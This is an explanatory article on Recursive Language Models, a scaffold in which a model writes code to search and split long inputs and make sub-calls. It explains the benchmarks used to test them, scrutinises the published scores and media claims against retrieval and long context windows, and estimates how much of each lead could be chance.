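# Benchmark results of Recursive Language Models against retrieval and long context windows

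## How a Recursive Language Model reads a long input

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is a way of running an existing language model on text too long for it to take in at once. The text stays outside the model, in the memory of a running program, and the model writes code to search it, split it and send pieces to further language-model calls. *Recursive Language Models* (Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, 2025), a paper from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduced the method and reported that it handled inputs up to a hundred times longer than the underlying models accept. An RLM is a scaffold, meaning software that surrounds a model and manages its inputs and outputs, so the neural network itself doesn't change.

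Zhang told the technology news site VentureBeat that RLMs work "in tandem" with retrieval and do not replace it. This is a weaker claim about retrieval than the one that circulated in early 2026, that RLMs had beaten both retrieval systems and million-token context windows on every benchmark tested. Harvey (2026) covered the work excitedly for the technology site eWeek on 13 January, in *MIT Just Solved AI's Memory Problem (And It's Brilliantly Simple)*. InfoQ was more careful in *MIT's Recursive Language Models Improve Performance on Long-Context Tasks*, reporting that the RLM outperformed "other strategies such as context compaction" on a wide range of benchmarks.

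Zhang introduced the idea in a blog post in October 2025, slightly before the paper. Prime Intellect, an AI company now working on RLMs, gives the same date, but *Alex L. Zhang*, a July 2026 profile in Scientific American, mistakenly puts the post in 2024. In the post, an RLM running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered more than twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5 on part of OOLONG, a test of combining facts scattered through a long text.

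The full paper followed on 31 December 2025. The researchers revised it in late January 2026 and again on 11 May 2026, and Metavert's *Recursive Language Models* lists the May text as the current one. According to the first abstract, RLMs "dramatically" outperform base models (the same models reading the whole input directly) and common scaffolds. The May abstract still uses "dramatically" but adds median margins over named rivals, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also reports on a small model that the researchers trained to work as an RLM. Harvey's piece, like anything else from the first weeks of January, predates both revisions.

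### Context windows and the ways around them

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and that providers bill for. One token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-page book with 300 words per page has about 120,000 tokens.

A context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, including the instructions, the question and the text. GPT-5's window in these tests was 272,000 input tokens. Developers can train models with longer windows, but Zhang told VentureBeat that an "entropy argument" implies they would need exponentially more training samples as the effective window grows. He offered this as a theoretical reason to look for other approaches, and the interview includes no measurements to support it.

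Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its input gets longer, even when the input fits in the context window. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *Context As An External Variable* that models lose track of details or "devolve into nonsense". Zhang's description to Scientific American concerns the amount of work more than the length of the input. He said that a model that can do each of two tasks separately does worse when a user gives it both together. Splitting a long job into separate calls should help with either problem, provided the job can be split.

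Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches the passages that best match a query and gives only those to the model. It suits questions that can be answered from a few passages. If the answer depends on every line of a file, leaving out any passage could make the answer wrong.

BM25 is a standard formula for the matching step. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, adjusting for document length. Rare words count more, and each further repetition of a word adds less to the score. Because BM25 compares words rather than meanings, a search for "doctor" does not match a passage that only mentions a "physician".

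Compaction summarises earlier text whenever the context window fills up, and the model continues from the summary. This lets a model process text of any length, but the model loses whatever the summary omits. VentureBeat pointed out that this makes compaction a poor fit for tasks that need a specific detail from far back in the text. The first two versions of the paper call this competing method the "summary agent", and the third calls it compaction.

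### The algorithm

VentureBeat traces the RLM to out-of-core algorithms, which handle data sets too large for a computer's main memory by leaving the data on disk and loading only the part needed at each moment. In an RLM, the context window corresponds to main memory, and a REPL corresponds to the disk. A REPL is an interactive programming session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. These tests used a Python REPL.

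Two kinds of model call take place. The root model writes the code and decides when to answer. A sub-call is a call to a language model made from inside that code, on a chosen piece of the input. Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as a short loop, Algorithm 1 in their paper:

1. The scaffold opens a REPL and stores the entire prompt there as a variable. It also adds a function that the code can use to call a language model.
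2. The root model receives a brief description of the variable, consisting of its length and a short prefix. The rest of the text stays in the session.
3. The root model writes a piece of code.
4. The REPL runs it. The code may print a slice of the text, search for a pattern or make sub-calls, including thousands of them inside a loop. The results stay in the session as new variables.
5. The scaffold adds the code to the root model's history, along with a shortened version of whatever the code printed.
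6. If the code has set a final answer, the scaffold returns it and stops. Otherwise the root model writes more code, and the loop goes round again from step 3.

The method depends on the shortening in step 5. Without it, a command to print the whole variable would put the full text into the root model's window, which the design is meant to prevent. If each round adds at most *c* tokens to the history and the window holds *K*, the root model has about *K*/*c* rounds, whether the input is ten thousand tokens long or ten million. At 2,000 tokens a round (a figure chosen for illustration), GPT-5's window would last for 136 rounds, each of which could launch any number of sub-calls.

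In their instructions to GPT-5, the researchers give the input's type, its total length in characters and the lengths of its chunks. They name the variable that holds the text and the function for sub-calls, which takes about 500,000 characters at a time. They also warn that printed output will be truncated, so they recommend sub-calls for anything that needs actual reading.

One of the worked examples that follow has a collection of documents about a million characters long and a question about how many jobs a certain author held. The sample code divides the collection into ten parts and sends each part to a sub-call with the same question and an instruction to answer only if confident. It stores the ten replies, then makes an eleventh call to combine them. The root model's window receives only about a line for each reply, not the million characters.

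Another example goes through a novel section by section. Each sub-call reads one section and collects information relevant to the question. Only the call on the last section also receives the notes from the earlier calls, which it combines with its own findings. The document example uses a separate eleventh call for this step. In both examples, the earlier calls don't receive one another's findings, so they could miss a clue that makes sense only alongside a passage in another part of the input. The root model has to choose a scheme that suits the question, and a bad choice can lose information that later steps won't recover.

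The root model chooses among strategies, some of which come from its instructions. Zhang, in a post that InfoQ quoted, called the approach "bitter-lesson-pilled", a reference to computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit computation tend to outperform hand-built expertise. The researchers did keep one set of instructions per model across all the benchmarks, but those instructions recommend a plan (inspect the text, choose a way to divide it, query each part, merge the answers) and strongly encourage the model to make sub-calls.

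RLMs rely on the assumption that long tasks can be split into smaller ones. Zhang argued in the same post that models can often ignore most of their input, and that they work more efficiently when they look at one part at a time. He told VentureBeat that most complex tasks can be split into smaller "local" ones, but that finding the split is "non-trivial" and the model has to be capable of it. With an RLM, the text no longer has to fit into the context window, but the model has to plan and program well.

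Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls that the scaffold allows. At depth 0, the root model can use code but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can make sub-calls to plain language models, each of which reads its piece in the ordinary way. From depth 2 upwards, a sub-call can start another RLM with its own REPL. For these runs, the researchers added a second function that falls back to a plain call once the code reaches the permitted depth. Many of the tests involve less recursion than the name "Recursive Language Model" suggests. The first version's results used depth 1, where no RLM calls another.

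The root model ends the loop by wrapping its answer in a tag, or by using a second tag to name the variable that holds the answer. In practice, models mix up the two tags and sometimes submit a plan as the answer. When the researchers collected a large model's runs to train a small one, they found that the large model had misused the first tag in 16% of turns and the second in 13%. They fixed the common mistakes with a script before training, and they describe the use of these tags as brittle.

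### Three differences from ordinary agents

An RLM takes in text and returns an answer like any other model, but internally it resembles an agent. An agent is a model that works in rounds, taking an action and reading the result before it takes the next. Agents that run code and call other models existed well before RLMs, so Zhang and colleagues compare their loop with a typical agent and identify three differences.

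A typical agent starts with the user's whole prompt in its context window, so the window limits the length of the input, and the agent needs something like compaction once its history outgrows the window. Being able to run code does not remove this limit by itself. The tests compared RLMs with CodeAct, an agent design in which the model acts by writing Python. CodeAct's instructions told the model to include all the data it needed in each block of code, so to process a long document with code, the model would have to read the document and then reproduce it. An RLM's code instead refers to the document by a variable name, which takes a token or two regardless of the document's length.

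The second difference between an ordinary agent and an RLM is how each returns its answer. An ordinary agent writes its answer token by token in one reply, so the answer cannot exceed the model's output limit. An RLM can build its answer in a variable over many rounds and then return the variable. This is irrelevant for most questions, since the answer is a name or a number. It is essential when the answer is a very long list, as it can be in a benchmark that asks for every pair of records that meets some condition.

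The last difference is that an RLM can start sub-calls from a loop in its code. Other agents that can delegate usually write out each request as a separate action, and few models will write a thousand requests in a row without skipping some. With a loop, a couple of lines of code can ask the same question about every line of a file. The number of calls can grow in proportion to the length of the input, or faster. For a file of 1,000 lines, asking about each line takes 1,000 calls, and asking about each pair of lines takes 499,500. That many calls would be too expensive, but they are usually unnecessary because the code can have a model label each line once and then compare the labels with ordinary program logic, which takes very little compute.

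Each of these features has some precedent. The earlier systems THREAD and Context Folding also let the model decide when to make sub-calls, but according to the researchers, they could not take inputs longer than the base model's window. DisCIPL had a model write a program containing sub-calls, but in a single step, so the model could not see an error and try again. Any coding agent that can read files can also use context offloading, which means putting the input in a file or variable instead of the model's prompt. Claude Code already has this property, the first of the three, when someone points it at a file. Zhang and colleagues' own contribution is to combine the three properties in a loop that lets the model correct its code as it goes.

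### The models in the tests

The main experiments used two root models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5 planned and wrote the code, while the weaker and cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls and so did most of the reading. Qwen3-Coder-480B is a large programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download its weights.

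The two models behaved differently under the same instructions. Qwen3-Coder tended to make a sub-call for everything, and made thousands of them on basic tasks. The researchers added a warning for that model alone, saying that calls were expensive and that each should include around 200,000 characters. The scaffold is therefore general across tasks, but its instructions needed some adjustment for the model.

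The root model also has to program well. In small trials, Qwen3-8B, which has about a sixtieth of Qwen3-Coder's parameters, struggled in the root role because it could not program well enough. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on 1,072 runs by Qwen3-Coder, selected from an original 2,250. They trained it only for the root role because they reasoned that a sub-call is an ordinary request that any language model can already handle.

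## The benchmarks and how they are scored

Zhang and colleagues organised their evaluation around the hypothesis that a model's effective context window, the length up to which it still performs well, is shorter for more complex tasks. They described a task's complexity by how much of the input the answer depends on and how that amount grows as the input gets longer.

The amount of information needed stays constant when someone wants one phone number from a directory, since the answer is on one line whether the directory has a thousand lines or a million. It grows linearly when someone wants the number of complaints in a file of customer messages, because every message must be read. It grows quadratically when the answer depends on pairs, as in finding every two messages that contradict each other. If the file doubles from 1,000 messages to 2,000, the number of messages to read also doubles,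 but the number of pairs roughly quadruples, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

Five benchmarks cover the three kinds of growth. Four of them make up the paper's main results table. The fifth, S-NIAH, appears only in a separate experiment that varies the input length.

| Benchmark | What the answer needs | Growth | Tasks | Input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | One sentence | Constant | 50 | 8,192 to 262,144 (about a million in the May version) | Right or wrong |
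| BrowseComp-Plus | Several documents out of 1,000 | Constant | 150 | 6 to 11 million | Percentage correct |
| LongBench-v2 CodeQA | A few files | Constant | 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | Percentage correct |
| OOLONG (trec_coarse) | Nearly every line | Linear | 50 | 131,000 | Exact match, with partial credit for numbers |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Nearly every pair of lines | Quadratic | 20 | 32,000 | F1 |

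### Tests that need a fixed part of the input

S-NIAH stands for "single needle in a haystack". *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) hides one sentence in a long run of essays or repeated filler. The sentence gives a "special magic number", such as 12345, and a question at the end asks for that number. An answer is correct if it contains the number.

Nearly all the models tested by the NVIDIA researchers behind RULER had almost perfect accuracy on this test, which the researchers considered a sign of only "a superficial form of long-context understanding". They built RULER to include harder tasks, such as following a chain of variables or finding the most common words in a list. Zhang and colleagues used only the simple needle search, as their example of a constant task. It is especially easy for a program that holds the text in a variable, because one keyword search can find the sentence.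 The standard instructions for the RLM also include a code example that searches for "the magic number", so a high RLM score on S-NIAH is weak evidence about its performance on unfamiliar tasks.

BrowseComp-Plus is much harder, although the number of documents it requires is also fixed. It grew out of BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that agents answer by searching the live web. Web results change, and when an agent fails, it's hard to tell whether the search engine or the model caused the failure. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents so that researchers could measure the two separately. They kept 830 questions after 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported every clue. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 "gold" documents that contain the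 final answer, and 76 "hard negatives", which are distractors that came up in searches related to the question.

One question asks who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth anniversary of a township festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment. The solver has to identify the stew (dinengdeng, from the Philippines), the town (Agoo) and the year (2017) before looking for the winner, Maria Dalmacio. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, GPT-5 put "dinengdeng" and "Agoo" into its first keyword search, apparently from its own knowledge. A model's score on the benchmark therefore depends on knowing what to look for as well as on handling a long input.

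Zhang and colleagues drew 150 of the 830 questions at random and supplied 1,000 documents with each. They always included the evidence and gold documents and chose the rest at random, so a wrong answer is never due to a missing document. The smaller collection may also make the search easier. Unless the researchers added hard negatives on purpose, a random draw of 1,000 from 100,195 documents would include, on average, fewer than one of a question's 76. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether each final answer matched the correct one. The RLM paper reports the percentage of correct answers.

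CodeQA comes from LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions in six categories. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) designed it to test deep understanding of the kinds of long text that people actually use. They told question writers to avoid simple lookups and questions that involve counting large numbers. Writers had to revise any question that three fast language models all answered correctly, or that a human expert answered correctly within three minutes.

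The code category has 50 questions, each about one software repository. In one example, the repository is for fine-tuning image-generating models and contains about 900,000 tokens. The solver has to choose the correct one of four long statements about how to use the repository. The correct statement describes preparing images with matching text files and then editing the configuration before training. The wrong statements are also detailed and plausible, and a solver may need to check several files to rule them out.

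With four options, random guessing gives 25% on average. Human experts scored 44% on the code questions. They could search within the files, but they could also give up after 15 minutes, so their score doesn't measure the best a person could do. Bai and colleagues checked 70 questions from across the benchmark and found two with problems in the answers. At that rate, one or two of the 50 code questions might have a faulty answer key.

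Zhang and colleagues treat CodeQA as a constant task because each question depends on a fixed number of files. This seems reasonable, but the label also covers needle searches, which are quite different work. A needle search ends once the program finds a matching sentence, while a solver answering a question about how a repository works has no such sign that it has read enough.

### A test that needs nearly every line

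In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) argued that existing long-context benchmarks mostly test retrieval, where the answer is in a small part of the text and the rest is noise. They wanted to test aggregation, which means judging each item and then combining the judgements. Each item had to be easy by itself, so they removed any that two modest models both mislabelled.

The RLM paper uses trec_coarse, one of OOLONG's ten text-classification datasets. Each line of the input contains a date, a user number and a general-knowledge question. The question belongs to one of six categories: location, human being, numeric value, entity, abbreviation, or description and abstract concept. For example, "Where is the Orange Bowl?" belongs to the location category. The input doesn't give the category, so the model has to infer it from the question's meaning. A typical task is to count the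 lines in one category or determine which of two categories is more common. An input of 131,000 tokens has about 3,200 lines. Bertsch and colleagues estimated lengths with the tokenizer of Llama 2, an older Meta model, so GPT-5's tokenizer would give a somewhat different count.

For a numerical answer, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error:

score = 0.75^|true count − given count|

Suppose 500 lines are about locations and a model answers 503. The error is 3, so the score is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42. An error of 1 would give 0.75, and an error of 10 would give less than 0.06. All other answers, such as a category, a date or a user number, score 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over the 50 tasks, as a percentage.

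The formula uses the absolute error, not the error relative to the count. With 3,200 lines and six categories, an average category has about 530 lines. A count that is off by 5 is wrong by less than 1% but scores only 0.24. In an input of 8,192 tokens, an average category would have about 33 lines, and an error of 1% would be less than one line. A model's score on counting questions can therefore fall as the input grows even if its percentage error stays the same, which affects the length curves discussed later.

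Not every OOLONG question requires reading every line. In one of the paper's sample runs, an RLM with Qwen3-Coder had to compare the frequency of two categories among 3,182 lines. Despite an instruction not to estimate, its code classified only the first 1,000 lines, and the answer was correct. Other question templates ask which user or which date appears most often. A short program that can access the text, as it can in an RLM, can answer those questions without understanding the text.

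Bertsch and colleagues foresaw this kind of solution, writing that an iterative system could, in theory, have a model label each line and then combine the labels deterministically. They defended the test by arguing that real users tend to give a model a large file and ask about it without first dividing up the work. They also built a second part, OOLONG-real, from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons role-playing games. Players wander off topic and return to earlier events, so a line often makes sense only with the dialogue before it. In their view, this part is not easy to turn into an iterative task.

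The RLM paper's OOLONG results come only from the part of the benchmark that is easy to divide. They fairly test whether a model can find and carry out a suitable division by itself, but they are poor evidence about long texts that are hard to divide. When Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct category for every line, scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The models struggled mainly to find the relevant lines and add them up, and ordinary code does both reliably once it has the labels.

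Two features of the dataset limit comparisons with other OOLONG results. Bertsch and colleagues used trec_coarse as one of two validation datasets, so it is not among the eight in their main test set. They also wrote only two input texts per dataset at each length and asked 25 questions about each, so the 50 tasks are less varied than they would be if each used a separate document. This adds to the sampling error discussed in the next section.

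### A test that needs pairs of lines

OOLONG-Pairs is the only one of the five benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues made. They kept the trec_coarse data and wrote 20 new queries, each of which asks for a list of all pairs of users that meet some condition. In one query, both users must have at least one question about a location or an abbreviation. Other queries set a different condition for each user. For example, one user must have exactly one question with a numeric answer, while the other must have at least one about a location and at least one about a description or abstract concept. Several queries also include dates.

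A group of *n* users contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. In one sample run with a 787-line input, the RLM's labels gave 131 users who met the condition, and therefore 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. The answer key may have a slightly different total, because these counts depend on the RLM's own labels.

The required format puts each pair on its own line, as in "(12258, 13647)". With five-digit user numbers, each line takes 15 characters, including the line break. The full list would have about 128,000 characters, compared with 76,803 in the input. An ordinary model would have to write out all of this, whereas an RLM can produce it with two nested loops. In this run, the model (Qwen3-Coder) built the list in its first step but then kept checking and regenerating it. It finally wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning the stored list.

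F1 is a score for lists that penalises both wrong entries and missing ones. Precision (*P*) is the share of the listed pairs that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the correct pairs that the model listed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a short but accurate list scores badly. If the correct answer has 8,515 pairs and a model lists 100 of them with no mistakes, its precision is 100%, its recall is 1.2%, and its F1 is 2.3%. A model that stops early or lists only a few examples will therefore score close to zero, even if it interpreted the question and classified every line correctly.

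A mistake about one user also affects every pair that includes that user. If a model misses 13 of the 131 users, about a tenth, it can form only 6,903 of the pairs and loses almost a fifth of the answer. Its F1 then falls to 90% even if every pair it lists is correct.

These features make OOLONG-Pairs a demanding test, although only the comparison of users and the length of the answer grow quadratically. The amount of reading grows linearly if a model labels each line only once. OOLONG-Pairs therefore favours methods that can run code over the whole input and return an answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues designed RLMs to do both, and they also designed the test. That doesn't make the test unfair, since people do sometimes need long lists of matches, but a large lead on it partly reflects the form of the answer and not just a difference in understanding long text.

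### Input lengths and the context window

Two of the four benchmarks in the main table have inputs too long for GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. BrowseComp-Plus inputs are always too long, at 22 to 40 times the length of the window. Some CodeQA inputs are also too long, probably a large share of them, because the median repository has 167,000 words and code usually takes more tokens per word than prose. An OOLONG input fills about half of the window, and an OOLONG-Pairs input fills about an eighth. GPT-5 can read the whole text on those two benchmarks, so the comparison with an RLM measures how well each method uses text that fits in the window.

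The longest input in the main table is about 40 times GPT-5's context window, well short of the hundredfold figure in the paper's abstract. The ratio is above 300 for the small Qwen3-8B, whose window the researchers treated as about 32,000 tokens.

The main table also has no test where the text is far longer than the context window and the answer depends on nearly all of it. The text in BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA can be that long, but the answer depends on a small part of it. In OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, the answer can depend on nearly every line, but the text fits in the window. So none of the four scores directly measures performance on a task like counting the exact number of complaints in ten million tokens of customer messages. The closest evidence comes from the length experiment, which in the May version extends OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs to about a million tokens.

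## The published scores and the claim of winning everywhere

Zhang and colleagues published their main scores in December 2025 and republished them in late January 2026 with one more method for comparison. The January table compares RLMs with four other ways of running the same model: the base model, the summary agent (compaction) and two versions of CodeAct. In the GPT-5 runs, the cheaper GPT-5-nano wrote the summary agent's summaries.

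In each round, a CodeAct agent writes its reasoning and then either runs a block of Python or gives its answer. One version in the table also has a command that searches the documents with BM25. Zhang and colleagues provided this command only on BrowseComp-Plus, so on the other three benchmarks the row labelled "CodeAct with BM25" is plain CodeAct. The other version can call a model from its Python code, as an RLM can, but it starts with the whole input in its context window.

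All scores are out of 100. An asterisk means that at least some of the inputs were too long for the method.

| Model | Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Base model | 24.0* | 0.0* | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | CodeAct with BM25 | 22.0* | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5 | CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0* | 0.0* | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5 | Summary agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
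| GPT-5 | RLM | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Base model | 20.0* | 0.0* | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeAct with BM25 | 24.0* | 12.7 | 38.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeAct with sub-calls | 26.0* | 0.0* | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Summary agent | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | RLM | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

The RLM outscored all four rivals in this table on all four benchmarks with both models, a total of 32 comparisons. In the January version, the only method that beat it on any benchmark was an RLM without sub-calls, which scored higher with Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

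GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because none of the inputs fit in its context window. The score reflects the size of that window and doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reasons over text that fits. VentureBeat wrote that the base models "failed completely" on this benchmark, which is true in the sense that they produced no correct answers, but is easy to misread as a finding about their reasoning.

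CodeQA has a similar problem, because only some of its repositories fit in the context window. GPT-5's 24.0 is slightly below the 25% that random guessing would give, presumably because inputs that did not fit counted as wrong answers. VentureBeat correctly reported that the RLM "more than doubled" this score, from 24% to 62%. But the summary agent, which can also take inputs of any length because it summarises as it goes, scored 58.0, a gain of 34 points over the base model compared with the RLM's 38.

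OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs are better tests of what a method does with the text, because the inputs fit in the window. Neither version of CodeAct beat base GPT-5 on OOLONG, but both scored far above it on OOLONG-Pairs, at 24.7 and 28.4 against 0.1. This makes sense if much of the difficulty of OOLONG-Pairs is in writing out the long list of pairs. The same agents scored 0.3 or less with Qwen3-Coder, though, so being able to run code was not enough.

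The RLM led in all 32 comparisons, but each was with another method running on the same model. It did not always win across models. On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM with Qwen3-Coder scored 44.7, while GPT-5 scored 51.0 with CodeAct and BM25 and 70.5 as a summary agent. GPT-5 with a non-RLM scaffold also beat the Qwen3-Coder RLM on CodeQA (58.0 to 56.0) and on OOLONG-Pairs (28.4 to 23.1). The Qwen3-Coder RLM beat all the GPT-5 rivals only on OOLONG, by 2 points. Picking the stronger model could easily matter as much as picking the RLM.

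### From the paper to the headlines

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that RLMs "dramatically outperform all other approaches at long-context processing", and did so "in most cases by double-digit percentage gains". In January they changed "dramatically" to "substantially" and "most cases" to "many cases". In May they also removed the word "all". By then they had added coding agents to the table, one of which scored higher than the January RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

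Even the first wording covers only the approaches the researchers tested, and most of the early press coverage stayed fairly close to it. VentureBeat named the rivals as CodeAct and summary agents and gave their scores. *Context As An External Variable* said only that the researchers had "reduced" the problems models have with long inputs. Harvey wrote that RLMs "beat both base models and common workarounds on complex reasoning benchmarks", which is a fair summary of the table, although the article does not identify the workarounds. Harvey also wrote that expanding context windows "isn't enough for real-world use cases". This is an argument about what lawyers and engineers need, and the article includes no score from a model with a longer window.

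*MIT's RLM Handles 10M+ Tokens, Outperforms RAG on Long-Context Benchmarks* (gentic.news, 2026) claims outright that RLMs eliminate the need for RAG. The article, dated 23 April, is AI-generated and gives a tweet as its source. It contains no score for any retrieval system. Its only two scores are 0.04 for base GPT-5 and 58.00 for the RLM, both on OOLONG-Pairs, where nobody tested a retriever. The article also wrongly says the code is not yet public, when InfoQ had already reported that it was on GitHub. It does advise practitioners to wait for peer-reviewed results before they abandon their RAG pipelines.

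The claim that circulated early in 2026 was broader, extending to million-token context windows and to every benchmark tested. The January table supports "every benchmark" if that means the four benchmarks and four rival methods in the table. Its support for the claim about RAG is limited to one column, BrowseComp-Plus, and one retriever. The evidence for the claim about million-token windows is much weaker. GPT-5's window is little more than a quarter of that size, so we can't tell from its scores how a model with a million-token window would have done.

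In the researchers' experiment on input length, base GPT-5 did slightly better than the RLM on short inputs, which contradicts the claim that the RLM wins everywhere. They concluded that the base model is the better choice below a certain input length. The January scores are still impressive, but the popular claim combines the RLM's sweep of a small table with two comparisons that the table mostly doesn't contain.

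### Percentages and points

Some of the figures quoted from the paper sound like differences in score when they are relative gains. A relative gain is a difference expressed as a percentage of the lower score:

relative gain = (higher score − lower score) / lower score

Zhang and colleagues write that the RLM with GPT-5 outperformed the base model on OOLONG by 28.4%. The RLM scored 56.5 and the base model 44.0, a difference of 12.5 points, which is 28.4% of 44.0. With Qwen3-Coder, the score rose 12 points, from 36.0 to 48.0, a reported gain of 33.3%. The percentage gain is larger with Qwen3-Coder, despite the smaller gain in points, because its base score was lower.

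*Recursive Language Models* also reports that the RLM beat both compaction and retrieval on BrowseComp-Plus by "over 29%". That figure matches the RLM's relative lead over compaction, since the RLM scored 91.3 and compaction 70.5, a difference of 20.8 points. The lead over retrieval was larger. CodeAct with BM25 scored 51.0, so the RLM led it by 40.3 points, or 79%.

Both gains in points and relative gains are valid. A relative gain is useful when the scores are of moderate size, but it becomes meaningless as the lower score approaches zero. For example, the gentic.news article divides 58.00 by 0.04 and reports "a 1,450x improvement". The January version of the paper rounds every non-zero score up to at least 0.1, which would make the same result a 580-fold improvement. The difference in points is about 58 in both cases.

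The same problem affects the May abstract, which gives one overall margin for each rival. It reports that RLMs on GPT-5 beat compaction by a median of 26%. The four relative gains over compaction in the May table are roughly 7% on CodeQA, 22% on OOLONG, 30% on BrowseComp-Plus and 57,900% on OOLONG-Pairs, so the median is 26%, halfway between the middle two. The mean would have been about 14,500%, so the median was a sensible choice. The median lead over compaction is about 15 points. The same method gives the abstract's 130% margin over CodeAct with sub-calls.

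The May version's table gives the RLM with GPT-5 a score of 56.0 on OOLONG, half a point lower than before, but the text still gives the gain as 28.4%, when the new score would make it 27.3%. The change is too small to affect any conclusion, but it explains why different articles quote slightly different scores for what looks like the same result.

How often the RLM has "double-digit percentage gains" also depends on whether gains are relative or in points. Against the best rival for each model on each benchmark, the RLM has a relative gain of at least 10% in six of eight cases, but a lead of at least 10 points in only four. "Most cases" was accurate for relative gains, but "many cases" is safer because a reader might think of points.

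Zhang and colleagues also report that a third large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 30% to 38% on OOLONG when it ran as an RLM. They describe this as a smaller gap than in the main experiments and explain that some runs used up their output tokens on reasoning before finishing. The gap is smaller in points, at 8 compared with 12.5 for GPT-5, but the relative gain of 27% is almost the same as GPT-5's. This is some evidence that the method helps models other than the two in the table, but 8 points on 50 tasks is equivalent to full credit on only four tasks.

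### How much of the lead could be chance

The benchmarks are small, so one task is worth 2 points on CodeQA and OOLONG, 5 points on OOLONG-Pairs and two thirds of a point on BrowseComp-Plus. The paper's table gives no error bars for the scores. The figures after the ± sign in most of its cells are standard deviations of the cost.

A rough error can be worked out from the published scores and the number of tasks. The usual measure is the standard error, which describes how far a result would typically move if someone repeated the test with a different sample of similar tasks. If two methods score *p*₁ and *p*₂ (as fractions) on *n* tasks each, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

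standard error = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

For the RLM and base GPT-5 on OOLONG, the standard error of the difference is √[0.565 × 0.435/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50], or about 9.9 points, so the RLM's lead of 12.5 points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in five. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they treat a difference as established.

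On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, the RLM scored 91.3 and compaction 70.5 across 150 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the RLM's lead is nearly 5 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance only a few times in a million. The table below applies the same calculation to the best rival in each case.

| Model | Benchmark | Best rival | Lead in points | Relative gain | Lead in standard errors |
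|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | Summary agent | 4.0 | 7% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | Summary agent | 20.8 | 30% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | Summary agent | 10.5 | 23% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | CodeAct with sub-calls | 29.6 | 104% | 2.0 or more |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | Summary agent | 6.0 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | Summary agent | 6.7 | 18% | 1.2 |
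| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | Summary agent | 3.9 | 9% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | CodeAct with BM25, summary agent | 22.8 | over 7,000% | 2.4 or more |

These estimates are approximate. The formula treats each task as either right or wrong, but OOLONG gives partial credit for numbers and OOLONG-Pairs uses F1. For a given average, scores vary most when each is either 0 or 1, so the formula tends to overstate the error on these two benchmarks. This is why the OOLONG-Pairs entries are marked "or more". With only 20 tasks, though, the estimate of the error is itself unreliable.

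The assumption of independence matters more, because all the methods attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one method is probably hard for another. If so, the real uncertainty about the difference is smaller than the formula suggests. The per-task results would show how strong the evidence is. On OOLONG, the RLM earned about six more tasks' worth of credit than base GPT-5. If it won six tasks outright and tied the rest, the probability of winning all six by luck would be 1 in 64, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads. If it won 16 tasks and lost 10, the difference could easily be luck.

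With GPT-5, the RLM's lead on CodeQA is too small to show that it is better than the summary agent. The RLM answered 31 questions correctly and the summary agent answered 29. Even if the RLM got all of those 29 and two others, the evidence that it is better would be only as strong as the evidence that a coin is biased after two tosses land heads.

OOLONG's 50 questions share two input texts, a further weakness that works in the opposite direction. A method that happens to mislabel one text badly could lose marks on many questions at once. If results for questions on the same text had a correlation of just 0.05 (a figure chosen for illustration), the standard error would grow by nearly half, and the lead over base GPT-5 would shrink from 1.3 standard errors to less than 1.

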